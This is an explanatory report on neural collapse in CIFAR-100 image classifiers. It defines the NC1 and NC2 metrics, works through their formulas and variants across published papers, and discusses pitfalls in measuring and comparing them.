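# Neural collapse in CIFAR-100 classifiers: what the NC1, NC2 and NC4 metrics measure and how they change during training

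## Image classifiers, their last-layer features and the CIFAR-100 dataset

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list. Just before it outputs the label, it turns the picture into a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. After long training, the vectors of each class nearly coincide, and the classes lie at nearly equal distances from one another. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named this geometric pattern neural collapse and measured it on seven image datasets, including CIFAR-100, a collection of very small photographs in 100 classes. Researchers still take the same measurements on CIFAR-100, most recently Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*.

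### From pixels to a label

A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the network's input is a vector x of 3,072 numbers. All the layers except the last together compute a function h, which turns x into a vector h(x) of p numbers. This vector is the last-layer feature of the image, and p is the feature width. Some papers call it the "last-layer activations" or "penultimate-layer features". In the networks of Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, p is 4,096.

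The last layer is a linear classifier. It consists of a matrix W with C rows, one for each class, and p columns, together with a vector b of C biases. It computes

z = W h(x) + b.

The C entries of z are the class scores, or logits. The score of class c is the inner product of h(x) with the row w_c, plus b_c, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. This linear classifier can only divide the feature space along flat boundaries. If photographs of otters and seals look alike, the layers that compute h have to move their features apart before it can separate them.

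### Loss functions and training

Training adjusts W, b and the parameters inside h to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the correct labels on the training images. Each label is represented as a one-hot vector with C entries, 1 for the correct class and 0 everywhere else.

Cross-entropy, the more common loss, converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class y:

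loss = −log [ exp(z_y) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)) ].

With 100 classes and equal scores, the cross-entropy loss is log 100, or about 4.6. If the correct class's score exceeds each of the others by 5, the prediction is correct but the loss is still 0.51. Increasing the margin to 10 reduces the loss to 0.0045 without changing the prediction. No finite margin makes the loss zero, so training can keep reducing it after the network classifies every training image correctly.

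Mean-squared error is the average squared difference between the scores and the one-hot vector. It is zero when the two are equal, and it penalises scores that overshoot as well as scores that fall short. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto preferred it to cross-entropy because it encourages collapse and allows a clearer mathematical treatment. They cite Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022) for this view.

The usual way to lower either loss is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the algorithm takes a small random batch of training images, computes the gradient of their loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. An epoch is one pass through the training set. With 50,000 images and batches of 128, an epoch takes 391 steps, and 350 epochs take about 137,000. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* uses the name SGD only for batches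 of a single image, but work on neural collapse also uses it for batches of 128.

The length of each step depends on the learning rate, η. Papyan and colleagues divided η by ten after one third of the epochs and again after two thirds, or near epochs 117 and 233 in a run of 350. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, followed the same pattern over 200 epochs, on datasets other than CIFAR-100. A sudden bend in a training curve near one of these epochs can come from the shorter steps alone. Most recipes also use momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step, typically 0.9, to each new one.

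Weight decay is a penalty that shrinks the weights at every step, with a strength λ. There are two ways to apply it, and Zhao and colleagues write out both for SGD with momentum. Coupled weight decay adds the penalty to the gradient, so that it enters the running step V:

V ← βV + gradient + λW, then W ← W − ηV.

Decoupled weight decay leaves V alone and shrinks the weights directly:

V ← βV + gradient, then W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηV.

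Without momentum the two rules are identical. With β = 0.9, a penalty that enters V builds up over successive steps to about ten times its size, so the same λ shrinks the weights roughly ten times as fast in the coupled form. The same reported setting, such as "weight decay 0.0005", may therefore shrink the weights at quite different rates in two papers. The same choice distinguishes two popular optimisers that rescale the step for each weight. Adam rescales the penalty along with the gradient, whereas AdamW applies it directly to the weights.

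### The dataset

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by labelling parts of 80 Million Tiny Images, a larger collection of images from the web. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes the composition of both. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, each with 500 training and 100 test images, so it is exactly balanced. The classes are grouped into 20 superclasses of five. The aquatic mammals superclass, for example, contains beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale. Ordinary training on the 100 classes does not use the superclass labels.

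CIFAR-10 has as many images as CIFAR-100, but in ten broad classes such as bird, ship and truck. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, suspect that it is harder to collect 500 distinct photographs of maple trees than 5,000 of birds. They also noticed that CIFAR-100's images, which include line drawings, cartoons and pictures with several objects of the same kind, were selected less strictly. CIFAR-10 excludes all of these. When they trained six network architectures on both datasets, each made about five times as many test errors on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10.

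| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 100 |
| Training images per class | 5,000 | 500 |
| Test images per class | 1,000 | 100 |
| Pairs of classes | 45 | 4,950 |
| Test error of ResNet-110, from Barz and Denzler | 5.3% | 26.1% |
| Test images with a near-copy in the training set, from Barz and Denzler | 286 | 891 |

People also find the classes hard to tell apart. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), paid workers relabelled the CIFAR-100 training images by choosing one of 20 groups and then a class within it. Their class labels differed from the official ones for 40.2% of the images, and their group labels differed for 25.6%.

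CIFAR-100 is a demanding test of neural collapse. Full collapse requires every pair of class means to be at the same angle, and CIFAR-100 has 110 times as many pairs as CIFAR-10. The angle between the otter and seal means must equal the angle between the otter and skyscraper means, even though otters look much more like seals.

With only 500 training images per class, a network has fewer features to bring together at each point, which if anything makes the training images easier to collapse. But a mean over 500 images predicts less accurately where new images of the class will fall. For a fixed function h, its sampling error is about 3.2 times that of a mean over 5,000. The difficulty therefore probably lies less in gathering the training features than in arranging the class means and handling unseen images.

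The near-copies in the table also make any measurement on the test set look better than it should. ResNet-110 misclassified only 2.9% of the test images that have a near-copy.

### Means and covariances

Three kinds of vector and three matrices describe how the features lie. Write h_ic for the last-layer feature of the i-th training image of class c. Then:

- the class mean μ_c is the average of h_ic over the 500 training images of class c;
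- the global mean μ_G is the average of the class means over all C classes;
- the centred class mean is μ_c − μ_G;
- the within-class covariance Σ_W is the average of (h_ic − μ_c)(h_ic − μ_c)ᵀ over all images and classes;
- the between-class covariance Σ_B is the average of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ over the classes;
- the total covariance Σ_T is the average of (h_ic − μ_G)(h_ic − μ_G)ᵀ over all images and classes.

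Each covariance is a p × p matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each of the p coordinates, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. Σ_W describes the scatter of features around their own class mean, and Σ_B the scatter of the class means around the global mean. The three matrices satisfy

Σ_T = Σ_B + Σ_W.

This follows from writing the difference between a feature and the global mean as h_ic − μ_G = (h_ic − μ_c) + (μ_c − μ_G) and multiplying out. The mixed terms cancel because the deviations from a class mean add up to zero within each class.

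In a toy case with p = 1 and two classes, one class has features 1 and 3, and the other has 7 and 9. The class means are 2 and 8, and the global mean is 5. Σ_W is then 1 and Σ_B is 9. Σ_T is the average of 16, 4, 4 and 16, which is 10, the same as Σ_W + Σ_B. If training moved the features to 2, 2, 8 and 8, Σ_W would fall to 0 and all the remaining spread would be between the classes.

The 100 centred class means add up to zero, so they span at most 99 dimensions. The feature space may have thousands of dimensions, and Σ_B is zero in every direction orthogonal to their span. The formula for NC1 has to account for this.

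### The terminal phase of training

The training error is the share of training images that the network misclassifies. The terminal phase of training begins once this error has effectively reached zero and continues while the loss keeps falling. Neural collapse mainly describes what happens to the features during this phase.

Papyan and colleagues start the terminal phase at the epoch when training accuracy reaches 99.9%, or 99.6% for the much larger ImageNet. They don't require 100% because earlier work had reported inconsistent and wrong labels in several of the datasets, which sometimes prevent a network from memorising every image. On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, the 99.9% threshold allows up to 50 errors.

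In *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets* (2019), Müller and Markert used a network to pick the 150 CIFAR-100 training images with the most suspicious labels and found that seven were mislabeled. They checked only 0.3% of the training set and kept the official label when in doubt, so the true number is probably higher. *Robust and On-the-fly Dataset Denoising for Image Classification* (2020) describes many "leopard" images that clearly show tigers or black panthers, although CIFAR-100 has a separate tiger class.

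A large network can still memorise a wrong label, but it cannot fit two different labels to the same image, as some of the CIFAR-100 training data would require. *Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2022) reports 14 images that occur twice in the training set, pixel for pixel. Nine of them have two different labels, including otter and seal, girl and baby, and snake and worm. Papyan and colleagues trained without data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping or flipping images, so the network receives the same input for both copies and makes the same prediction. It must therefore misclassify at least one copy of each of these nine images, which limits training accuracy to 99.982%. CIFAR-10 has no exact duplicates.

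The contradictory pairs also prevent complete collapse. Both copies have the same last-layer feature, which cannot equal two different class means. As long as the means of otter and seal differ, Σ_W stays slightly above zero on the unaugmented training set, however long training lasts.

### The four properties

Papyan and colleagues describe neural collapse through four properties that a network approaches as training goes on:

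- NC1: the features of each class gather at their class mean, so that Σ_W shrinks towards zero.
- NC2: the centred class means approach equal lengths and equal, maximal angles, an arrangement with the name simplex equiangular tight frame (simplex ETF).
- NC3: the rows of W line up with the centred class means, up to a common scale.
- NC4: the network comes to pick the class whose mean is nearest to the feature in Euclidean distance.

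NC3 matters below only where NC2 or NC4 depends on it.

Each property has a metric that would be zero under perfect collapse. In the review *Neural Collapse*, Kothapalli (2022) counts a network as collapsed if all four metrics tend to zero. Real runs stop after a finite number of epochs, with a very small learning rate. Zhao and colleagues point out that the metrics then usually level off at small positive values, and that no rigorous criterion exists for deciding whether collapse has occurred. A final value therefore means little unless it is compared with the value at the start of the same run, or with the final value of another run measured the same way.

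## NC1: measuring the spread of features within a class

The standard NC1 metric compares how far features scatter around their own class mean with how far the class means lie from the global mean:

NC1 = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C.

Tr is the trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. Σ_B† is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B, used because Σ_B usually has no inverse. Papyan and colleagues tracked this quantity in 2020, and Kothapalli uses the same formula, as do Zhao and colleagues. *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (2022) relates this quantity to Fisher's ratio, a classical statistic for how well measurements separate groups.

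In the earlier toy case, where Σ_W is 1 and Σ_B is 9, NC1 is (1/9)/2, or about 0.056.

### How the formula works

Σ_B has p perpendicular axes, its eigenvectors u_k. The eigenvalue λ_k is the variance of the class means along axis u_k. An ordinary inverse would replace every λ_k by 1/λ_k, which is impossible if some of them are zero. On CIFAR-100 at most 99 are non-zero, one for each dimension that the centred class means can span. The pseudo-inverse inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the rest at zero. Written out axis by axis, the metric becomes

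NC1 = (1/C) · Σ_k (u_kᵀ Σ_W u_k) / λ_k,

where the sum runs over the axes with λ_k > 0. The numerator is the variance of features around their own class mean along one axis. Each term is therefore noise divided by signal, which is why Papyan and colleagues describe the trace as an inverse signal-to-noise ratio. The same amount of noise counts for more along an axis on which the class means barely differ, where it is more likely to mix up classes. They add that the rescaling and rotation by Σ_B† put the noise into a common frame of reference, so that one epoch can be compared with another.

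NC1 does not depend on the overall scale of the features, because multiplying every feature by 10 multiplies both covariances by 100. Σ_W alone would be a poor metric, since a network could reduce it a hundredfold by shrinking every feature to a tenth of its size, without separating the classes any better. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, require Σ_B to stay above zero, which excludes the case where every feature is zero. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) notes that Σ_W → 0 implies a small relative spread only if the class means also stay well apart, as NC2 requires.

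### Spread outside the span of the class means

NC1 does not measure spread along directions in which the class means are all equal. With 4,096-dimensional features and 100 classes, it measures spread in at most 99 dimensions and leaves out at least 3,997. If each feature in the toy case gains a second coordinate, +5 for one image of each class and −5 for the other, the class means are all 0 in that coordinate. NC1 therefore stays at 0.056, although the features now lie much further from their class means.

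A simpler ratio, Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), does reflect this spread. It divides the total variance within classes by the total variance between them, and in the toy case it rises from 0.11 to 2.9. Tirer and colleagues prefer this ratio because it is easier to analyse and the trace of a covariance matrix is zero only if the matrix is zero. *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?* (2024) also uses it and lists three other papers that do.

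Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, found spread of this kind in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They split the within-class variance into two parts. During training, the part inside the span of the class means fell steadily, while the part outside it kept growing. They also prove that the loss does not prevent this growth. If the feature dimension p is larger than the number of classes C, the last layer's weights W map some directions in feature space to zero. Features can scatter arbitrarily widely along these directions without changing the scores, the class means or the loss. The proof assumes that the loss contains no penalty on the features.

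As a result, one ratio can fall during a training run while the other does not. Xu and Liu trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with three learning-rate and weight-decay settings. The pseudo-inverse trace fell during training, but Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B) showed no consistent collapse. On ImageNet both fell, which they attribute to there being fewer feature dimensions per class. ResNet18 has about 51 dimensions per class on CIFAR-10 and about 5 on CIFAR-100, and ResNet50 has about 2 on ImageNet. CIFAR-100 should therefore lie between the two cases, closer to ImageNet.

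A very small NC1 means that the features have collapsed in the directions that separate the class means, but Σ_W may still be nonzero in other directions. Once NC3 holds, the rows of W lie in the span of the class means, so this remaining spread cannot affect the classifier's scores.

### A worked example with 10 and 100 classes

The following calculation is original to this report and uses idealised features. Suppose that the centred class means form a perfect simplex ETF, each with length r, and that the features in every class have variance σ² in each of the p coordinates, with no correlation between coordinates.

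1. The total between-class variance, Tr(Σ_B), is r². It is divided equally among C − 1 axes, so every non-zero eigenvalue is r²/(C − 1).
2. On each of these axes the noise is σ², so the ratio of noise to signal is (C − 1)σ²/r².
3. Adding up C − 1 such terms and dividing by C gives NC1 = (C − 1)²σ² / (C r²).

This is about 98σ²/r² for 100 classes and 8.1σ²/r² for 10, so at equal relative noise, NC1 is 12 times as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. It is higher because the same total signal is spread over 99 axes instead of 9, and the metric adds up the noise on all of them. Dividing by C removes only one of the two factors of C − 1. The squared distance between two class means, 2r²C/(C − 1), is only 9% smaller with 100 classes, so the higher NC1 does not mean that the classes are 12 times harder to tell apart.

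For the same features, Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B) is pσ²/r², which doesn't depend on the number of classes. With p = 512, it is 5.2 times the standard NC1 for 100 classes and 63 times for 10. With p = 4,096 and 100 classes, it is 42 times the standard NC1. The two metrics therefore have no fixed conversion factor, and for real features the factor also depends on how much of the noise lies outside the span of the class means.

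This matters for published cut-offs because both quantities are called "NC1". *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (Rupa, 2026) defines NC1 as Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B). On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, it counts a network as collapsed when this ratio is below 0.01, or below 0.05 for shallow networks and some activation functions. For the idealised features with p = 512, C = 100 and σ²/r² = 0.0001, the standard NC1 is 0.0098, just under the stricter cut-off, but Rupa's ratio is 0.051, above both cut-offs.

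Even the pseudo-inverse formula comes in several versions. Xu and Liu leave out the division by C, which makes every value on CIFAR-100 100 times as large. *Imbalance Trouble* (2022) keeps the division but defines Σ_W as a sum over images and Σ_B as a sum over classes, whereas the standard definitions use averages. On a balanced dataset, this multiplies the result by the number of images per class, which is 500 on CIFAR-100 and 5,000 on CIFAR-10.

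### Comparing classes in pairs

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, measure the spread for two classes at a time. Their class-distance normalised variance (CDNV) for classes i and j is

V_ij = (v_i + v_j) / (2‖μ_i − μ_j‖²),

where v_i is the average squared distance of class i's features from their mean. Neural collapse in their sense means that the average of V_ij over all pairs tends to zero. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, omit the 2 in the denominator, so their values are twice as large.

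On CIFAR-100, the CDNV gives one value for each of the 4,950 pairs of classes, so a high value identifies a specific pair whose features overlap, such as otter and seal. The trace combines all classes into one number and cannot show which pairs overlap. Unlike the trace, the CDNV also includes spread outside the span of the class means. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that the CDNV takes less computation for high-dimensional features because it needs only variances and distances. With p = 4,096, each covariance matrix in the trace formula has 16.8 million entries.

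An average over pairs can still hide a few classes that lie close together, so Galanti and colleagues also tracked the smallest distance between any two class means. They found that this distance tends to grow during training on CIFAR-FS, a dataset made from the CIFAR-100 classes.

In an appendix they compare the CDNV with the trace, which they too leave undivided by C, for networks trained on 5 to 60 classes. Both fell during training, and they conclude that the two definitions behave in essentially the same way. The trace was higher for networks with more classes, which they attribute to the harder optimisation problem. The worked example suggests that part of the increase comes from the formula itself. At constant relative noise, the undivided trace rises from 16σ²/r² for 5 classes to 3,481σ²/r² for 60, whereas the CDNV rises by only 23%.

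*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024), a study of language models, divides the CDNV by an extra factor of ‖μ_i − μ_j‖², which gives more weight to poorly separated pairs. This makes the result depend on the scale of the features, so doubling all the features divides it by four.

Luthra and colleagues use a directional CDNV, which is the variance of class i's features along the line from μ_i to μ_j, divided by the squared distance between the two means. Only variation along this line can place a feature closer to μ_j than to μ_i. By Chebyshev's inequality, the share of class i's features that lie closer to μ_j is at most four times the directional CDNV, so a value of 0.001 limits that share to 0.4%. They found that the directional CDNV falls sharply in networks trained without labels, even where the ordinary CDNV remains large.

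The table gives each measure for the idealised features of the worked example, with p = 512, as a multiple of σ²/r².

| Measure | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, the standard NC1 | 8.1 | 98 |
| Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†), not divided by C | 81 | 9,801 |
| Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B) | 512 | 512 |
| CDNV | 230 | 253 |
| Directional CDNV | 0.45 | 0.50 |

### Sources of error in the measurement

The standard formula divides by each λ_k, so a single axis with almost no signal can dominate the result. Suppose the noise-to-signal ratio is 0.01 on all 99 axes, so NC1 is 0.0099. If the signal on one axis falls to a thousandth of its value and the noise stays the same, NC1 rises to 0.11.

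Some of these near-empty axes are real and reflect classes that the network barely separates. Others appear because rounding errors produce tiny non-zero eigenvalues where those of Σ_B should be exactly zero. Software such as PyTorch discards eigenvalues below a threshold, but Xu and Liu warn that the right threshold varies with the architecture, dataset and training algorithm. Keeping only the largest C − 1 eigenvalues removes the rounding errors and leaves the real near-empty axes. In Xu and Liu's ImageNet network, the 999th eigenvalue, the last that can be non-zero, was about 0.002.

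*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.001. If the threshold is absolute rather than a fraction of the largest eigenvalue, NC1 depends on the scale of the features. Shrinking all features by 30% would roughly halve the eigenvalue of 0.002 and push it below the threshold. NC1 would then drop because the calculation would omit the axis on which the classes are worst separated.

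Xu and Liu avoid the problem with their Variability Collapse Index, 1 − Tr(Σ_T† Σ_B)/rank(Σ_B), where the rank is the number of non-zero eigenvalues. It inverts the total covariance Σ_T, whose eigenvalues are larger and more even. The index lies between 0 (full collapse) and 1, and it is directly related to the lowest mean-squared error that any linear classifier can reach on the features. It also stays the same under every invertible linear change of the features, whereas the standard trace can change. In their two-dimensional example, a shear that the last layer could undo doubles the trace.

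Measuring on a sample of the images makes the features look more collapsed than they are. With m images per class, the variance around the sample's own mean is on average only (m − 1)/m of the true variance, so it is 10% too low with ten images and always zero with one. Errors in the estimated means also add (v_i + v_j)/m to the expected squared distance between them. With ten images per class, a pair with a true CDNV of 1 has a measured value of roughly 0.75, and a pair at 0.01 has one of roughly 0.009. The bias is stronger early in training, so the measured fall in CDNV is too small.

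Xu and Liu used 50,000 ImageNet training images, or about 50 per class. CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training images in total, so there is little reason to sample. Rupa computed the metrics over all the training images in datasets of similar size at every epoch.

Data augmentation also spreads features within a class, since random crops and flips of one photograph produce different features. Rupa trained on CIFAR-10 without it for this reason. Xu and Liu trained with augmentation but turned off the random changes when they measured the features. Measuring on augmented images would count the differences between crops of a single photograph as within-class variance. Values from these three procedures are not directly comparable.

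NC1 also varies so widely that plots need a logarithmic axis, which Papyan and colleagues used. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* reports values for ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 that range from 0.001 with mean-squared error to 2.991 with a contrastive loss, which pulls features of the same class together and pushes others apart. On a linear axis that reaches 3, values of 0.001 and 0.01 would both look like zero. On a logarithmic axis, however, a fall from 0.001 to 0.0001 takes up as much height as a fall from 10 to 1, although it removes far less of the spread.

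## NC2: measuring the arrangement of the class means

NC2 measures how close the centred class means, m_c, are to forming a simplex ETF, in which all the means have the same length and every pair is separated by the same angle, which is as large as possible. A small NC1 does not determine this arrangement. In a simplex ETF, three class means are the vertices of an equilateral triangle, four are the vertices of a regular tetrahedron, and 100 are the vertices of the corresponding figure in 99 dimensions.

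### The simplex ETF

Papyan and colleagues define the standard simplex ETF as the columns of the C × C matrix

M* = √(C/(C−1)) · (I − (1/C)·11ᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones. For 100 classes, each column has one entry of 0.995 and 99 entries of −0.01005. Every column has length 1, and the inner product of any two is −1/(C−1). Rotating the columns, rescaling them or placing them in a larger feature space gives another simplex ETF, so class means only have to match the shape of M*.

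The value −1/(C−1) follows from centring. Suppose that all the m_c have length r and every pair has the same cosine q. The centred means add up to zero, so the inner product of m_1 with their sum is also zero:

0 = m_1ᵀ(m_1 + … + m_C) = r² + (C−1)·r²·q.

Dividing by r² gives q = −1/(C−1). Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) use the same step in a proof in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*.

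Among arrangements of C vectors of equal length, the simplex ETF has the largest possible minimum angle between pairs. For any C vectors of length r, the squared length of their sum is r² times (C plus the sum of the cosines over all ordered pairs of distinct vectors). A squared length cannot be negative, so the average cosine is at least −1/(C−1). At least one pair must therefore have a cosine of −1/(C−1) or higher, and the simplex ETF is the only arrangement in which no pair exceeds this value.

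The target cosine is −0.111 for 10 classes, an angle of 96.4°. For 100 classes it is −0.0101, or 90.6°, which is hard to distinguish from a right angle. Two means in the 100-class simplex are only 0.5% further apart than perpendicular means of the same length, compared with 5% for 10 classes.

NC2 also depends on the sign of the cosine. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) points out that reversing one vector of an equiangular tight frame gives another such frame, because the general definition concerns lines rather than directions. The new frame no longer satisfies NC2, although with 100 classes the reversed vector's cosines with the other vectors change only from −0.0101 to +0.0101.

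### Measuring lengths and angles separately

Papyan and colleagues track three quantities, all of which are zero for a perfect simplex ETF:

- the standard deviation of the lengths ‖m_c‖ divided by their average (the coefficient of variation);
- the standard deviation of the cosines over all pairs of classes;
- the average of |cosine + 1/(C−1)| over all pairs.

The first quantity tests for equal lengths, the second for equal angles and the third for the target angle. For class means, however, the third adds little to the other two. If the lengths are equal, the zero-sum condition fixes the average cosine at exactly −1/(C−1), however irregular the arrangement, so the standard deviation of the cosines already measures their typical distance from the target. The third quantity can't exceed this standard deviation, and is about 0.8 times as large if the cosines follow a bell curve.

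Evidence of neural collapse on CIFAR-100 therefore has to come from how closely the individual cosines cluster around −0.0101, not from an average close to that value.

### The Frobenius distance

Many papers combine lengths and angles in one number. They put the m_c into the columns of a matrix M and compute the Gram matrix G = MᵀM, whose entries are the inner products of all pairs of class means. The measure is

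‖ G/‖G‖_F − (1/√(C−1))·(I − (1/C)·11ᵀ) ‖_F,

where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The second matrix is the Gram matrix of a simplex ETF, scaled to norm 1. Zhao and colleagues attribute this version to Kothapalli.

For centred class means the formula simplifies to

√(2 − 2·√(n/(C−1))), with n = Tr(Σ_B)²/Tr(Σ_B²).

Here n is the effective number of axes over which the between-class variance is spread. It equals C − 1 if Σ_B has C − 1 equal non-zero eigenvalues, and 1 if it has only one non-zero eigenvalue. For 100 classes, a distance of 0.2 corresponds to about 95 of the 99 possible axes, and 0.41 to about 83.

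The simplified formula also gives the worst possible value, which occurs when all the class means lie on one line. It is 1.34 for 100 classes and 1.15 for 10. Zhao and colleagues report 1.15 for one ten-class run on FashionMNIST, which used decoupled weight decay and only the sign of each update, so that network's class means must have lain almost on a single line.

A moderate Frobenius distance can come from the lengths of the class means or the angles between them. If the means are nearly perpendicular but their lengths have a coefficient of variation of 0.1, the distance is already about 0.2. Measuring length and angle separately shows which is responsible.

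Zhao and colleagues print the formula with an extra factor of 1/C². Their reported values cannot include it, because no ten-class result could then exceed about 0.012, and their lowest is 0.14. On CIFAR-100 the factor would divide the result by 10,000, so a reader who finds an extremely small NC2 should check for it first.

### Class means or classifier weights

Some papers use the same formula with WWᵀ in place of MᵀM, which measures the arrangement of the classifier's weight vectors, but still call the result NC2. *Are All Losses Created Equal* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2022) does this in its experiments, which include CIFAR-100. Zhao and colleagues call this version NC2W and trace it to Zhu and colleagues (2021).

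The two versions agree if NC3 holds, because the weight vectors are then proportional to the centred class means. Until then they can differ. Weight vectors, unlike centred class means, need not sum to zero, so their average cosine carries information that the average cosine of class means does not. For example, one hundred perpendicular weight vectors of equal length have a Frobenius distance of 0.10, but centred class means cannot form this arrangement because they sum to zero.

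The weight-based version can also change when the classifier's behaviour doesn't. Adding one fixed vector to every row of W changes all of an image's scores by the same amount. This changes WWᵀ but not the prediction or the cross-entropy loss. Zhao and colleagues tracked the sum of the rows separately, as NC0, and found that it grew during training with AdamW.

A third version uses the product WM. Zhou and colleagues call it NC3, and Zhao and colleagues call it NC2M. The numbering also varies. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, call the alignment of features and weights NC2 and the simplex arrangement NC3.

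### A worked example with 100 classes

The figures in this example are original calculations, not published results. The example has 100 class means of equal length, whose cosines differ from the target of −0.0101 by a root mean square of 0.02.

1. There are 9,900 ordered pairs, so the errors in the Gram matrix have a Frobenius norm of 0.02 × √9,900, or 1.99.
2. The Gram matrix of the perfect simplex has a norm of 100/√99, or 10.05.
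3. The ratio is 0.198, and the exact formula gives 0.195.

For small errors, the Frobenius distance is roughly the root-mean-square error in the pairwise cosines times (C−1)/√C, where C is the number of classes. This factor is 9.9 for 100 classes and 2.8 for 10. A typical error of about one degree per pair, or 0.02 in the cosine, therefore gives a distance of about 0.2 with 100 classes but only 0.06 with 10, so values from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are not directly comparable.

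The obvious comparison is with independent random directions. In p dimensions, these are nearly perpendicular if p is large, and their cosines have a standard deviation of about 1/√p. For p = 4,096, that is 0.016, which is larger than the difference in cosine between the simplex angle and a right angle.

The table compares several arrangements of 100 means. The means with random directions start with equal lengths, and centring barely changes those lengths. In the superclass row, classes in the same CIFAR-100 superclass have a cosine of 0.2 (an angle of 78°), and all other pairs share the cosine that makes the means sum to zero.

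| Arrangement | Standard deviation of cosines | Average distance from −1/99 | Frobenius distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex ETF | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random directions, p = 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.15 |
| Bell-shaped errors of 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| Random directions, p = 2,048 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.21 |
| Superclass members closer together | 0.043 | 0.017 | 0.40 |
| Random directions, p = 512 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.41 |

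### Reading a small value

At width 4,096, 100 random directions would give a Frobenius distance of 0.15. A trained network with the same value has well-spread class means, but this doesn't show that training has arranged them into a simplex more exactly than chance would. At width 512, the random value is 0.41, so a distance of 0.15 would be good evidence of a regular arrangement. Interpreting an NC2 value therefore requires knowing the feature width, and comparing two networks of different widths requires the random baseline for each.

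The class means of an untrained network do not usually point in random directions. Zhao and colleagues use the value at initialisation as their baseline for a network without neural collapse. In their FashionMNIST example, SGD reduced this value from about 0.8 to 0.29. Random directions for 10 classes would give 0.13 at width 512, so the untrained network's class means were much less spread out than random ones. A large fall from initialisation shows that training separated the means, but only a comparison with the value for random directions shows whether the trained means are arranged more regularly than random ones.

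The superclass row shows that the choice of measure also matters. Only 200 of the 4,950 pairs belong to the same superclass, so their large errors have little effect on the average absolute error, which is slightly lower than for random directions at width 2,048. The Frobenius distance squares the errors, which gives large ones more weight, and it is almost twice as large as for those random directions. The average absolute error alone can therefore hide the pairs that are hardest to separate, such as otters and seals.

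Even an NC2 of zero does not determine which class sits at which corner of the simplex. Gao and colleagues fixed the classifier to a simplex ETF before training and repeated the run with ten rotations and ten reassignments of classes to corners. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, test accuracy differed noticeably between runs that all reached 100% training accuracy. They used the same random seed throughout, but some of the difference may still be ordinary variation between runs, because a different classifier changes training much as a new seed would.

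### Networks with fewer than 99 features

A simplex ETF with C corners spans C − 1 dimensions, so 100 classes need a feature width p of at least 99. Alcala and colleagues state this condition as p ≥ C − 1. Papyan and colleagues require p ≥ C because they construct the ETF by rotating M* from a C-dimensional space, and Zhou and colleagues assume p > C in their theorem. Common image classifiers meet all three conditions on CIFAR-100.

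For narrower networks, *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the simplex ETF with a softmax code. This is a set of C points on the unit sphere that maximises the smallest distance between any point and the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex region that contains them). If p is at least C − 1, the softmax code is the simplex ETF.

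Their theory covers networks that scale every feature and every weight vector to length 1 and divide the scores by a small number τ, the temperature, before computing cross-entropy. They prove that the best weight vectors form a softmax code as τ approaches 0. The proof uses the unconstrained features model, a simplified model of training that treats the last-layer features as free variables.

The exact shape of a softmax code is unknown for most widths. Alcala and colleagues determined it for p + 2 ≤ C ≤ 2p, where p is the width and C is the number of classes. For 100 classes, this covers widths from 50 to 98. In this range, the cosine between any two classes is zero or negative, and the best arrangements contain smaller simplices at right angles to one another. Alcala and colleagues also prove that the optimal features in this range coincide with the weight vectors of their classes.

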